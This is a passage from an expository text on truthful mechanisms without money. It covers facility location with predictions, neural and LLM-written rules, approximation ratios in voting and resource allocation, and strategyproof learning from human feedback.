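If the prediction is right, it is the midpoint between the two outermost residents, so the rule builds there and the consistency is 1. If the prediction is wrong, the library still goes at or between the homes of the two outermost residents, so the robustness is 2, as for the town hall rule. The best deterministic ratio without a prediction is also 2, so using one does not worsen the worst-case ratio.

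A slightly wrong prediction raises the ratio only slightly. Suppose residents live at 0 and 10, so the best site is 5, but the prediction is 6. The longest walk is then 6, or 1.2 times the optimum of 5. Agrawal and colleagues define the error η as the distance from the prediction to the best site, divided by the optimum. Here η is 1/5. In general, MinMaxP has a ratio of at most 1 + η, and never more than 2.

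*Strategyproof Facility Location with Prediction* (Chan, Lin and Wang, 2025) proved that no deterministic truthful rule has a better ratio than MinMaxP for any η. It also proved that MinMaxP is the only deterministic truthful rule that treats all residents alike and has a consistency below 2 and a finite robustness. For the main step, suppose residents live at 0 and 1, the prediction of 1/2 is right, and a rule builds at 0.6. If the residents instead live at 0.4 and 0.6, a truthful rule must still build at 0.6, because otherwise a resident could gain by lying. The prediction is still right, but the longest walk is 0.2 and the optimum is 0.1, so the consistency is at least 2.

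MinMaxP is truthful only if the reports do not influence the prediction. Suppose residents live at 0 and 1, and the town builds a library this year with a prediction of 1/2. Next year it will build a playground, using the midpoint of this year's reports as the prediction. If the resident at 1 reports 2 this year, the library is still built at 1/2, so the lie does not hurt her. Next year's prediction is then 1, and the playground is built where she lives. She gains by lying over the two years, even though the rule is truthful in each year alone.

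### The trade-off in the plane

In a two-dimensional town, the designer can apply MinMaxP separately to the east–west and north–south positions. The library then goes to the point nearest the prediction in the smallest upright rectangle that contains all the reports. For the maximum cost, the consistency is again 1, but the robustness is 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The coordinate-wise median, which uses no prediction, has a ratio of 2.

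For example, suppose three residents live at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−0.71, −0.71), each at a distance of 1 from the best site, (0, 0). If the prediction is (1, 1), the library goes there because that point is a corner of the rectangle, and the third resident walks about 2.41, or 1 + √2. Agrawal and colleagues proved that any deterministic truthful rule that treats residents alike and has a consistency below 2 has a robustness of at least 1 + √2, so a designer has no reason to look for a compromise between the two rules.

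For the social cost, the designer can choose how far to trust the prediction. The coordinate-wise median has a ratio of √2. Agrawal and colleagues add c·n copies of the prediction to the n reports before taking the medians, where c is at least 0 and less than 1. The guarantees are

consistency = √(2c² + 2) / (1 + c) and robustness = √(2c² + 2) / (1 − c)

The table shows what this means for a town of 100 residents.

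| c | Copies of the prediction | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 1/4 | 25 | 1.17 | 1.94 |
| 1/2 | 50 | 1.05 | 3.16 |
| 3/4 | 75 | 1.01 | 7.07 |

No deterministic truthful rule that treats residents alike offers a better combination. Most of the benefit comes from the first 25 copies, which improve the consistency by 0.25 and worsen the robustness by 0.53. Going from 50 to 75 copies improves the consistency by only 0.04 and worsens the robustness by 3.9.

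To choose a row, the designer needs an estimate of how likely the prediction is to be right, as well as the two guarantees. Suppose she thinks it is exactly right with probability p and assumes the worst case otherwise. If she weights the two guarantees by p and 1 − p, 25 copies are better than none only when p is above about 68%, and 50 copies only when p is above about 83%. These thresholds are pessimistic, because a nearly correct prediction seldom leads to the worst case.

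A prediction can also be far from the best site and still be nearly as good. Suppose 51 people live at one end of a mile-long road and 49 at the other. The best site is at the larger group, for a total walk of 49 miles. A prediction at the other end is a mile off, but the total walk is 51 miles, 4% more. *Mechanism design augmented with output advice* (2024) therefore measures a prediction by ρ, the ratio of building at the predicted site, which is 1.04 here. It proves that the median with added copies has a ratio of at most √2 · ρ for every c. In this town, that is at most 1.47 even with c = 0.9, for which the robustness is 19.

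### Lotteries and richer predictions

The town can use a lottery to choose between MinMaxP and Left-Right-Middle, which uses no prediction and has a ratio of 3/2 for the maximum cost on a street. If the town runs Left-Right-Middle with probability q and MinMaxP otherwise, the consistency is 1 + q/2 and the robustness is 2 − q/2, so they add up to 3 for every q.

*Randomized Strategic Facility Location with Predictions* (Balkanski, Gkatzelis and Shahkarami, 2024) proves that no lottery that is truthful in expectation has a better combination of consistency and robustness, even if the prediction gives every resident's address. A better combination could have been possible, because the consistency guarantee applies only when the whole prediction is right and is therefore easier to satisfy when the prediction is more detailed.

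Chan and colleagues showed that, for an error of η, the mixture's ratio is at most 1 + q/2 + (1 − q) · min(1, η). At η = 1/2 this equals 3/2 for every q. A designer should therefore use MinMaxP alone if they know the error is smaller than 1/2 and ignore the prediction if they know it is larger, so mixing is useful only if they do not know how large the error is.

More detailed predictions do help in the plane. Balkanski and colleagues start from Centroid, a truthful lottery whose ratio for the maximum cost is 2 − 1/n with n residents. They use a prediction of which residents live furthest out and apply Centroid to at most three of them. This gives a consistency of 2 − 1/3, or about 1.67, for any number of residents, and a robustness of 2.

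Barak, Gupta and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *MAC Advice for Facility Location Mechanism Design*, study predictions of individual addresses that may be wrong for a few people and slightly off for the rest. For one facility, they use the point with the smallest total distance to all the predicted addresses, because a few bad predictions move it very little. On a street, this point is the median. If 10 out of 100 predicted addresses are arbitrarily wrong and the others are exact, the median of the predictions still lies between the 40th and 60th true addresses. For some unbalanced cases with two facilities, their truthful lottery has a better approximation ratio than the 4 that the Proportional mechanism guarantees without predictions.

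### Other objectives

On a street from 0 to 1, MinMaxP has unbounded robustness for the lowest utility, for the same reason as the leftmost rule. If residents live at both ends and the prediction is 1, the resident at 0 has a utility of 0. In *Mechanism Design for Facility Location using Predictions*, Walsh (2025) argues for judging rules by both the longest walk and the lowest utility, and designs rules with parameters that trade consistency for robustness.

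For example, a town could move any prediction below 1/4 up to 1/4 and any prediction above 3/4 down to 3/4 before running MinMaxP. Measured by the lowest utility, the robustness falls from unbounded to 2.5 and the consistency rises from 1 to 7/6. Measured by the longest walk, the consistency rises from 1 to 2. Chan and colleagues' result implies a loss of this kind, because the town no longer uses MinMaxP.

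The envy ratio is the utility of the best-off resident divided by that of the worst-off. Aziz, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Facility Location Mechanisms for Envy Ratio*, give a rule with a parameter α between 1 and 2. It places the facility at the prediction if that lies between 1 − 1/α and 1/α, and otherwise at the nearer end of that interval. Its consistency is α and its robustness is α/(α − 1).

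With α = 1.5, the library is always between 1/3 and 2/3. If residents live at 0 and 1/3, the correct prediction is 1/6, but the rule places the library at 1/3. The utilities are then 2/3 and 1, an envy ratio of 1.5, while a library at 1/6 would give both residents equal utility. If residents live at 0 and 2/3 and the prediction is wrongly 2/3, the rule places the library at 2/3. The utilities are then 1/3 and 1, an envy ratio of 3.

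Aziz and colleagues proved that no deterministic truthful rule that treats residents alike has a better combination of worst-case ratios than their own rule, which never uses the reports. Judged by these ratios alone, a town has no reason to ask residents where they live. Without predictions, the best deterministic ratio is 2. The town can achieve it by always building in the middle, and Phantom-half, which does use the reports, has the same ratio.

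Lotteries do better than deterministic rules for the envy ratio. Without predictions, the best ratio Aziz and colleagues found is about 1.89. The guarantees of their lottery with predictions depend on how far the prediction is from the middle of the street. For a prediction of 0.1, the lottery has a consistency of 1.36 and a robustness of 2.4, whereas the deterministic rule with the same consistency has a robustness of about 3.8.

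Predictions can also be useless. *Mechanism Design with Outliers and Predictions* (2025) studies objectives that leave out a fixed number of residents. For the maximum cost, it proves that any deterministic truthful rule with a consistency below 2 has unbounded robustness. To illustrate, suppose there are three residents and the objective leaves one out. If two of them live at the same address, the optimum is 0, so a rule with finite robustness must build there. If the three live at 0, 1/2 and 1, the best sites are 1/4 and 3/4, where the longest walk that counts is 1/4. If the rule builds to the left of 1/2, the resident at 1 can report 1/2 to move the library there. If it builds to the right, the resident at 0 can do the same. A truthful rule with finite robustness must therefore build at 1/2, where the longest walk that counts is twice the optimum, whatever the prediction.

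### Neural networks trained on sampled towns

A designer with data on many past inputs can also search for a rule that does well on average across them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the designer represents the rule as a neural network, adjusts its parameters to improve the average result on sampled inputs, and adds terms to the training objective that discourage profitable lies.

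Golowich, Narasimhan and Parkes (2018), in *Deep Learning for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design*, used two kinds of neural network to apply this approach to facilities on a street. One, MoulinNet, can represent only truthful rules. Moulin's general formula, which allows some residents more influence than others, has one fixed number for each group of residents, and the number cannot fall when the group grows. MoulinNet learns these numbers under that constraint. With several facilities, each has its own formula, and a lie can only leave a facility where it is or move it further from the liar.

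The other network, RegretNet, has no such restriction. Its training penalises regret, the average amount a resident gains from the best lie the training procedure finds. Golowich and colleagues call the resulting rules "almost strategy-proof" and report that they are at least as good as the best percentile and dictatorial rules.

A mechanism that assigns students to schools can also be truthful by construction. In *MenuNet* (2026), a network calculates a menu of admission chances for each student from the preferences of all the others. A student's own report affects only what she gets from her menu, so she has no reason to misstate her preferences. *Regularized Proportional Fairness Mechanism for Resource Allocation Without Money* (2025) instead allows some incentive to lie. Its network achieves higher Nash welfare than an earlier one without increasing what agents can gain from lying.

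### Rules written by language models

In *Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design*, Thach, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write rules as short Python functions. Their program keeps a population of rules, asks the model to combine or modify them, and retains those with the best scores. When the search stalls, the model also writes new prompts for itself.

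A rule's score is its average cost over 1,000 sampled towns, plus 1 if it fails a test of truthfulness. The street has length 1, so a rule that fails cannot score better than one that passes. In the test, each resident tries ten false addresses in each town, and the program averages her largest gain from each town over all the towns. A rule fails if any resident's average is above a threshold the researchers chose.

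The table gives the average walk in metres on a street one kilometre long. Five residents live at random addresses, and the average counts one of them five times as heavily as each of the others.

| Rule | Two libraries | Three libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed sites | 127.1 | 85.7 |
| Best percentile rule | 81.2 | 33.2 |
| Best dictatorial rule | 69.9 | 33.5 |
| RegretNet | 63.2 | 39.1 |
| MoulinNet | 53.8 | 25.6 |
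| Language model | 52.4 | 20.9 |
| Optimum (not truthful) | 43.8 | 16.3 |

With two libraries, the language model's rule is about 3% better than MoulinNet, and no profitable lie turned up in the test. With three, it is 18% better, but the average gain from lying in the test was 1.7 metres, so part of the improvement may come from relaxing truthfulness. When addresses follow a normal distribution and there are two libraries, the best rule has the same average walk as the optimum, 23.0 metres, and an average gain from lying of 4.0 metres. The search may have found the optimal rule, which the threshold permitted.

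When Thach and colleagues set the threshold to zero, the rules still generally did better than the alternatives across many sets of weights. The advantage is small when all residents have equal weight. For five residents and two libraries, the average walk is 83.7 metres, compared with 84.0 for the best percentile rule and 103.7 for MoulinNet. MoulinNet can represent the percentile rules, so its training must have missed a better solution.

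### A rule that passed the test

For two libraries, the language model's rule in the table sorts the residents by address, splits them into a left and a right half, and builds a library at the weighted median of each half. When there are five residents and one has weight 5, that resident always gets a library at her own address, and nobody can gain by lying.

Thach and colleagues constructed a town where the same rule fails. Its six residents live at 0, 1/13, 10/13, 11/13, 12/13 and 1. The first three have weight 5 and the others have weight 1. If all are honest, the libraries go to 1/13 and 12/13, and the resident at 10/13 walks 2/13. If she instead reports an address just beyond 11/13, she moves into the right half, where she outweighs the other two together. The library then goes to the address she reported, which cuts her walk almost in half.

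They found this example because they could read the code. A researcher has no comparable way to see where a neural network that passes the same test might fail.

A test on samples can also miss profitable lies in the setting it covers. True regret depends on the best possible lie, so testing only some lies can underestimate it but never overestimate it. In the town of six, the profitable lies cover 1/13 of the street, and ten random addresses all miss that stretch about 45% of the time. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (2026) examined four neural networks for auctions and found that the standard tests systematically miss significant violations of truthfulness, especially in larger problems.

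### What each guarantee rests on

A computer search can also lead to a proof. Rogowski and Dziubiński certified lotteries for road networks that came from a search Claude Opus 5.5 ran over more than 100 experiments. Another search, using rounded arithmetic, found a lottery for three residents on a ring road with a ratio of about 1.0723. This is lower than the certified ratio, but Rogowski and Dziubiński report it only as numerical evidence. They also found a counterexample to Meir's published lottery, which shows that proofs by hand can fail too.

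| Kind of rule | Basis for truthfulness | Basis for performance |
|---|---|---|
| MinMaxP | Proof for any number of residents | Proof for every town, with a better ratio if the prediction is close |
| MoulinNet, *MenuNet* | Form of the network | Average over sampled inputs |
| RegretNet | Search for profitable lies in sampled inputs | Average over sampled inputs |
| Rules written by a language model | Test of sampled lies, and code that people can read | Average over sampled inputs |
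| Certified lotteries | Exact check for one road network and number of residents | Exact check of the ratio for the same case |

A town can train any network on past data to predict the best site, pass the prediction to MinMaxP, and still have the guarantees in the first row. The town does not have to test the network for truthfulness, because MinMaxP is truthful for every prediction that does not depend on the current reports. Even if the network is badly wrong, the longest walk is at most twice the optimum.

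## What a ratio tells a designer

A guarantee of 2 allows a longest walk of one kilometre in a town where 500 metres is possible, and a council may find that a poor reason to adopt a rule. Hartline (2010), in *Approximation in Mechanism Design*, expects a seller to react similarly to an auction that may earn only half of the possible profit, but he gives several reasons to value the auction anyway. The factor of 2 covers every case in a large family, and a simulation may show that the auction does much better in the seller's own case. For many problems nobody knows the optimal mechanism, so the alternative is an improvised one with no guarantee. An optimal mechanism also depends on the details of its model, so it may do badly if bidders collude or the seller's market research is wrong.

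### The price of a constraint

Hartline also uses the ratio to identify which design features matter. A feature is a detail if some mechanism without it comes close to the optimum, and essential if every mechanism without it falls far short. For example, the auction that maximizes revenue treats bidders differently when their values follow different distributions. Under a standard assumption about those distributions, a second-price auction with the same minimum price for everyone still earns at least a quarter of that revenue. Hartline takes this as a reason eBay could keep a single minimum price.

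Roughgarden describes the same method as a way to measure how much is lost to a side constraint. Suppose a seller with one item and one buyer doesn't know the distribution of buyers' values, only what one earlier buyer would have paid. If she charges that amount, her expected revenue is at least half of what she could earn if she knew the distribution, again under a standard assumption.

How much a designer loses by banning payments depends on the problem. If a town places one library to minimize the total walk, the ban causes no loss, because the median is optimal. If the goal is to minimize the longest walk, the best truthful rule has a ratio of 2, or 3/2 with a lottery. If the town has one item to give to one of n people, and their values have no common scale, the best ratio is n, because a truthful rule cannot use the sizes of the values they report. With payments, a second-price auction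 gives the item to whoever values it most. Hartline writes that payments are "very important" for maximizing total value, which is right for the item but not for the library.

He points out that a seller can simulate the recommended auction alongside one of her own and use whichever earns more. If she uses her own, it has the same guarantee. This works because she knows the distribution of values and chooses before anyone bids. The advice needs care in settings without money, because a town that chose between two truthful rules after reading the reports could lose truthfulness.

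Suppose residents live at 0, 0.6 and 1, and the town hall is at 0.5. The town builds at either the median report or the town hall, whichever makes the longest walk shorter according to the reports. If everyone reports truthfully, the longest walk is 0.6 to the median and 0.5 to the town hall, so the town builds at 0.5. If the resident at 1 reports 1.2, the longest reported walk is 0.6 to the median and 0.7 to the town hall. The town then builds at 0.6, and her walk falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The town could compare the two rules on past data instead, but then the guarantee covers only the average over towns like those in the data.

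### Choosing a voting rule by its ratio

Hartline does not count an approximation factor as a positive result if it grows with the size of the problem. In his experience, such a factor points to a bad mechanism, a poor understanding of the optimum or incompatible assumptions. He still values lower bounds that grow, because they identify essential features. Many ratios for mechanisms without money grow, including those for allocating items and for voting, so an election with many candidates is a good test of how far a ratio can guide the choice of a rule.

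Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen looked for the best truthful rule for m candidates when each voter's values run from 0 to 1. With probability 3/4, their rule elects a candidate uniformly at random. Otherwise, it picks a random voter and elects one of her √m (rounded down) favourite candidates, each with equal probability. They proved that the winner's expected total value is at least 0.37·m^(−3/4) times the best candidate's total.

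The proof shows why the rule relies so much on chance. Since the rule uses only rankings, it is enough to consider values close to 0 or 1. Suppose there are 10,000 candidates, so each voter has a shortlist of 100 names. Let X be the best candidate. Every voter values some candidate at 1, so with n voters a random candidate has an expected total value of at least n/10,000.

- If X's total is at most n/5, the random pick alone achieves at least 0.75 · 5/10,000 = 0.000375 of it.
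- If the values for all candidates add up to at least 5n, the random pick alone gives an expected total of at least 0.75 · 5n/10,000. X's total is at most n, so the fraction is again at least 0.000375.
- Otherwise more than 20% of voters value X at almost 1. Those among them who leave X off their shortlist value more than 100 candidates that highly, so they make up less than 5% of voters. At least 15% therefore have X on their shortlist, and X wins with probability at least 0.25 · 0.15/100 = 0.000375.

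A rule that always picks a candidate at random guarantees 1/m of the optimum, or 0.0001 here, so reading the ballots a quarter of the time nearly quadruples the guarantee. But with 53 or fewer candidates, 0.37·m^(−3/4) is less than 1/m, so the proven guarantee is worse than that of random choice. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) notes that the growth rates of such ratios are well understood for rules that use rankings, and therefore asks how to calculate a given rule's exact worst case.

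Three elections with 100 candidates show how differently the rules behave. Each entry in the table gives the expected total value as a share of the best total. In the first column, everyone values X at 1 and the others at almost 0. In the middle column, the voters' favourites are spread evenly over the other 99 candidates, and everyone ranks X second with a value of almost 1. In the last column, three rivals each have the support of a third of the voters, and each voter ranks the other two rivals last. All other values are almost 0.

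| Rule | Shared favourite | Shared second choice | Three rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random candidate | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Random voter's favourite | 100% | 1.0% | 100% |
| Majority vote between two random candidates | 2% | 3.0% | 0.06% |
| Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen's rule | 3.25% | 4.2% | 4.75% |

The last column shows why a majority vote between two random candidates has a worse guarantee than picking one candidate at random. Any of the other 97 candidates beats a rival with two thirds of the vote, so a rival wins only if both random candidates are rivals, which happens about once in 1,650 elections. The guarantee of the majority vote shrinks like 1/m², compared with 1/m for a random candidate.

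Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen's rule has the best guarantee of the four, at 1.17% for 100 candidates, but it elects a candidate whom everybody likes best only 3.25% of the time. Choosing a random voter's favourite guarantees 1.01% and always elects a unanimous favourite. Tossing a coin to decide which of these two rules to use is still truthful, guarantees at least their average, 1.09%, and elects a unanimous favourite more than half the time. A designer who picks the rule with the best ratio would miss this option.

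Rules based on rankings cannot do much better. Suppose there are 1,001 candidates and 1,100 voters. A thousand voters each have a different favourite, value everyone else at almost 0 and rank X last. Each of the other hundred values eleven candidates at almost 1. She ranks ten from a group of her own first and X eleventh. The total value is almost 100 for X and about 2 for each other candidate.

Gibbard's 1977 theorem shows that a truthful rule based on rankings is a lottery over rules that depend on one ballot and rules with only two possible winners. If a rule depends on one ballot and treats all candidates alike, a candidate can't have a better chance than anyone ranked above her, so X's chance is at most 1/11 on a ballot that ranks her eleventh. Only one ballot in eleven ranks her there, so her overall chance is below 1%. If a rule has two possible winners picked at random, X is one of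 them even less often. The expected total is therefore below 3, or 3% of the optimum. Elections like this one show that truthful rules based on rankings can't guarantee more than order m^(−2/3). *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes* later raised the best known guarantee from order m^(−3/4) to that limit.

Truthful rules that also use the voters' scores are less well understood. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen proved that none can guarantee 94% of the optimum, but this bound is far above what any known rule guarantees. With three candidates, using scores improves the guarantee. A lottery by Uriel Feige and Moshe Tennenholtz draws a voter at random and uses her score α for her second choice. Her favourite wins with probability (4 − α²)/6, her second choice with probability (1 + 2α)/6 and her last choice with probability (1 − α)²/6. If she reports a when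 her true value is α, her expected score is (4 − a² + α(1 + 2a))/6, which is largest at a = α, so she has no reason to lie. Mixing this lottery with the rule that picks a random voter's favourite guarantees more than 0.660 of the optimum, while no truthful rule based on rankings can guarantee more than 0.641.

When each voter's values add up to 1 and the number of candidates, m, is large, using scores hardly improves a truthful mechanism's guarantee. *On the Welfare of Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (Bhaskar and Ghosh, 2018) proves that no truthful lottery in this setting can guarantee more than order 1/√m of the optimum. The harmonic rule, which ignores scores, already guarantees order 1/√(m log m).

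Replacing the worst case with an average does not always favour sensible rules either. *Beyond the worst case* (2023) proves that the average ratio in randomly generated electorates can be of order m for every rule, so a rule that always elects the same candidate is close to the best. In the example behind this result, only about one value in the electorate is above zero, and the rankings give very little information about where it is.

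### Which optimum to compare with

All these ratios compare a rule with an optimum that may be out of reach for any rule with the same constraints. Hartline discusses a similar comparison for a gambler who sees prizes one at a time, knows how likely each prize is, and must take or refuse it before seeing the next. If he sets a single threshold in advance and takes the first prize above it, he can expect at least half of what a prophet who foresees every prize would get. Hartline calls the comparison with the prophet intuitively the wrong one, because the gambler should care about the best strategy open to him. The comparison is still useful because no strategy can do better than the prophet.

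The best achievable result can be far from the best result possible with full information. Suppose a gambler can take a prize of 1 on the first day or wait for the second day, when the prize is 100 with probability 1/100 and otherwise nothing. Every strategy gives him an average of 1, but a prophet who knows both prizes in advance averages 1.99. The gambler's ratio relative to the prophet is therefore almost 2, even though he cannot do better. A town trying to minimize the longest walk is in a similar position, since it would need to know the true addresses to be sure of finding the midpoint.

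Without a distribution over inputs, comparing a rule with the best truthful rule for each input gives the same ratio as comparing it with the optimum. For any given town, the rule that always builds at that town's best site is truthful because it ignores the reports, so the best truthful rule for that input achieves the optimum. Hartline compares auctions with the best truthful mechanism, but there the seller knows the distribution of values, and one mechanism is best on average.

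Another option is to hold the benchmark to the same fairness requirements as the rule. *The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* (Lou and Luo, 2026) does this for computing clusters. Each user needs resources such as processors and memory in fixed proportions, and her utility is the share she can use of the resource she needs most. The rule must give each user at least the utility she would get from an equal split, and nobody may prefer another user's allocation to her own. The paper's measure, the fair-ratio, compares the rule with the best allocation that meets both requirements.

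When there are many users, a rule that guarantees everyone at least the utility of an equal split has an ordinary ratio determined by that guarantee alone. Suppose 98 of 100 users need processors and memory equally, one needs almost only processors and one almost only memory. The highest total utility is almost 2, reached by giving all the processors to one specialist and all the memory to the other. Under the guarantee, the other 98 users each get at least 1/100 of both resources, so they use at least 98% of each, and the total utility is at most 0.98 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 1.02. As the number of users grows, the ratio of every such rule approaches 2, or m with m resources, so it can't help a designer choose among them.

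The most common rule, Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF), gives every user the same share of the resource she needs most and stops when some resource runs out. Suppose 99 users need almost only processors and one needs almost only memory. Under DRF each gets about 1/99 of her main resource, for a total of 1.01, and most of the memory stays idle. Giving the last user the rest of the memory would raise the total to almost 2 without making anyone envious. The fair-ratio reflects this loss, which comes from DRF itself.

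| Rule for two resources | Ordinary ratio | Fair-ratio with many users |
|---|---|---|
| DRF | 2 | 2 |
| UNB | 2 | 1.5 |
| BAL* | 2 | 1.333 |
| Hybrid | 2 | 1.268 |
| Adaptive-Speed Fairness | 2 | 1.094 |
| Corrected Resource Balancing | 2 | 1 + 1/n for n users |

All six rules are truthful and fair. UNB, BAL* and Hybrid are earlier rules, and the last two are Lou and Luo's. Corrected Resource Balancing starts from the fair allocation that best balances the load on the two resources. It then makes a correction the size of one user's share, which removes the incentive to shift the balance by lying.

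The ordinary ratio measures the loss from requiring fairness and truthfulness together, and the fair-ratio measures the further loss from truthfulness once fairness is required. In a large cluster with two resources, that further loss is almost zero. With three or more, Lou and Luo proved that every truthful rule that guarantees each user at least the utility of an equal split has a fair-ratio of m, so the fair-ratio again cannot rank these rules. Lotteries do no better if every draw must meet the guarantee.

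*Sublinear Metric Distortion for Matching* (2026) mentions a similar benchmark from work on stable matching, where researchers compare a mechanism's welfare with that of the best stable matching. A matching is stable if no two participants would both rather be with each other than with their partners. The paper also cites Basteck and Ehlers's proof that no other truthful rule that meets an extra invariance condition improves on random priority for everyone. That comparison needs no benchmark, and neither does Gao and Zhang's result that the scheduling mechanism K is at least as good as P on every input.

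### Giving up truthfulness

A designer can also ask how much better a rule could do if it did not have to be truthful. The answer depends on what people report when they can benefit from lying. Researchers usually assume that people reach an equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only her own report. The price of anarchy is the largest factor by which an equilibrium's result can be worse than the optimum.

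When n people share n items, requiring truthfulness worsens the best possible guarantee by at most a constant factor. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proved that random priority's ratio of order √n is the best for truthful rules. *Social Welfare in One-Sided Matching Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2015) proved that every rule has a price of anarchy of at least order √n, even if it is not truthful and asks people for numerical values. For deterministic rules, the price of anarchy is at least of order n². Random priority has equilibria in which some people lie, but its guarantee holds in those too.

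The best-known alternative to random priority is probabilistic serial, in which everyone "eats" her favourite item at the same speed and moves on to her next choice when the item runs out. The fraction she has eaten of an item is her probability of getting it. This rule is not truthful. Suppose Ann and Bea both prefer A to B to C, and Cleo prefers B to C to A. Ann values A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0. If she reports her true ranking, she gets A with probability 1/2 and B with probability 1/6, for an expected value of 0.65. If she ranks B first instead, she gets B with probability 1/2 and A with probability 1/4, for an expected value of 0.70.

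Probabilistic serial still has a price of anarchy of order √n when n people share n items. Suppose 100 people share 100 items and each person's values add up to 1. Anyone who reports honestly gets at least the average of her values, 1/100, so in equilibrium everyone gets at least that much and total utility is at least 1. Christodoulou and colleagues also proved that if an item runs out at time t, anyone who ranks it first can eat at least t/4 of it. Since nobody can gain by switching to that ranking in equilibrium, each person's utility is at least t/4 times her value for the item.

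By time 0.1, the 100 people have eaten the equivalent of ten items, so at most ten items have run out. Those items contribute at most 10 to the optimum. For every other item, the person who gets it in the best assignment already has at least 1/40 of its value in equilibrium. The optimum is therefore at most 10 plus 40 times the equilibrium total, which is at most 50 times that total. For n people, the same steps give a bound of 5√n.

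Giving up truthfulness in voting can make the outcome much better or arbitrarily bad. Suppose a rule elects the candidate with the highest total score, each voter has one point to divide among the candidates, and everyone gives her whole point to a candidate whom nobody likes. With three or more voters, no single voter can change the result, so this is an equilibrium, and the price of anarchy is unbounded. But Bhaskar and Ghosh found that the price of anarchy is close to 1 if the voters reach equilibrium through a natural process of adjusting their votes. They also designed an approximately truthful rule with a ratio close to 1, whereas the ratio of every exactly truthful lottery grows at least as fast as √m.

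The gain from dropping truthfulness depends on whether the rule has access to scores. *Truthful and Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization in Multi-Winner Elections* (Bhaskar and colleagues, 2018) found that if a rule sees only rankings, requiring truthfulness makes the approximation ratio essentially no worse. A designer who plans to collect only rankings might as well insist on truthfulness. One who can collect scores has to decide whether voters are likely to settle on a good equilibrium without it.

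### Good averages and bad draws

A lottery's ratio describes its average result, so two lotteries with similar ratios can carry very different risks. Left-Right-Middle carries little risk, because even a bad draw is no worse than what the best deterministic rules guarantee.

The Proportional mechanism for two libraries is riskier. In the town with one resident at 0, ninety-eight at 1 and one at 1000, its average of 3.76 times the optimum comes from these draws:

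| Total walk, as a multiple of the optimum | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% |
| 98 | 0.9% |
| 999 | 0.19% |

Two-Extremes always gives 98 times the optimum in this town. Most people would still choose the lottery, but the choice is harder if the last resident lives much further away. Doubling her distance roughly halves the chance of leaving her without a library but doubles her walk when that happens, so the average hardly changes.

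Anshelevich and colleagues describe a measure that reflects such risks, the squared distortion, which averages the square of the ratio. If the last resident lives at 1,000,000, the squared distortion is about 2 million for the Proportional mechanism and 98² = 9,604 for Two-Extremes. The lottery therefore has a far better expected ratio than Two-Extremes but a far worse squared distortion.

The same problem arises when a random voter's favourite wins an election. Suppose 99% of voters stand where candidate X stands, and 1% stand with candidate Y at a distance of 1. Y wins with probability 1%, and the total distance is then 99 times the optimum. The expected ratio is 1.98, but the average of its square is 99. Under the Random Referee rule, two random voters name their favourites and a third random voter chooses between them. Y then wins only if at least two of the three voters support her,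 which happens about 0.03% of the time, and the average square falls to 3.9. Anshelevich and colleagues report that Random Referee keeps the squared distortion below a constant in every election. They also report that if a rule asks voters only for their top few candidates, its squared distortion must grow at least in proportion to the number of candidates.

Random Referee reduces the risk but is not truthful. Suppose a voter likes A best and C almost as much, the other named candidate is B, and the referee prefers C to B and B to A. The voter does better by naming C, because C then wins, whereas naming A would elect B. Gibbard's theorem shows that the only truthful mechanisms that respect unanimous preferences are lotteries over dictators.

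Chance also makes a result harder to explain. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that lotteries beat the best deterministic ratio of 3 for distances but are often less transparent. The paper gives a rule that limits the use of chance by making a list of candidates deterministically, then electing one of them, each with equal probability. The list's length does not depend on the size of the election, and the ratio is below 3 by a fixed amount. This result is about the information in rankings and does not require truthfulness.

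### Learning from human feedback

AI developers often train their systems on people's judgments of which of two responses is better, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Labelers who disagree about how the system should behave have a reason to exaggerate. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the training algorithm as a mechanism without money. Each of k labelers has a reward function, a weighted sum of known features of a response. An honest labeler is more likely to choose the response with the higher reward. The algorithm uses all the labels to choose a policy, meaning a way of responding, and the objective is the labelers' average reward.

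Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that two existing algorithms are not truthful. Under one, a labeler who strongly disagrees with all the others can bring the average reward close to zero by exaggerating her view of a feature that nobody cares about.

With k labelers, no truthful algorithm can guarantee more than 1/k of the optimal average reward, even with unlimited data. The proof turns the training problem into an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a truthful algorithm must either always follow one fixed labeler or choose between two fixed options. Suppose it follows one of ten labelers. That labeler values response A at 1 and response B at 0.99, while the other nine value A at 0 and B at 1. The algorithm chooses A for a total of 1, although B would give 9.99. If it can choose only between two fixed options, the labelers may value both at almost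 nothing.

If rewards are never negative, following a randomly chosen labeler guarantees 1/k on average. The bound therefore means that no truthful algorithm does better in the worst case than letting one random labeler decide.

The guarantee falls from 1/10 with 10 labelers to 1/100 with 100 because the worst input gets worse, with 99 people instead of 9 on the losing side. Truthful training need not get worse on average as more people take part. If the labelers are drawn at random from one large population, following one of 100 serves that population exactly as well on average as following one of 10. The bound doesn't measure how much a truthful algorithm loses when labelers mostly agree, or show that a manipulable algorithm does better once people start to lie.

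The 1/k figure also depends on having many possible policies and no common scale for rewards. If there are only three options and each person's values run from 0 to 1, a truthful lottery guarantees about 0.6 of the optimum for any large number of voters.

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the bound by restricting the problem, much as the street example restricts preferences to single-peaked ones. They assume that a policy can set each feature independently within a fixed range. Their algorithm estimates each labeler's weights, takes the median weight for each feature and chooses a policy cautiously to allow for estimation errors. With perfect estimates, this is a majority vote on each feature, because the policy sets a feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. A labeler cannot change the majority by exaggerating her weight.

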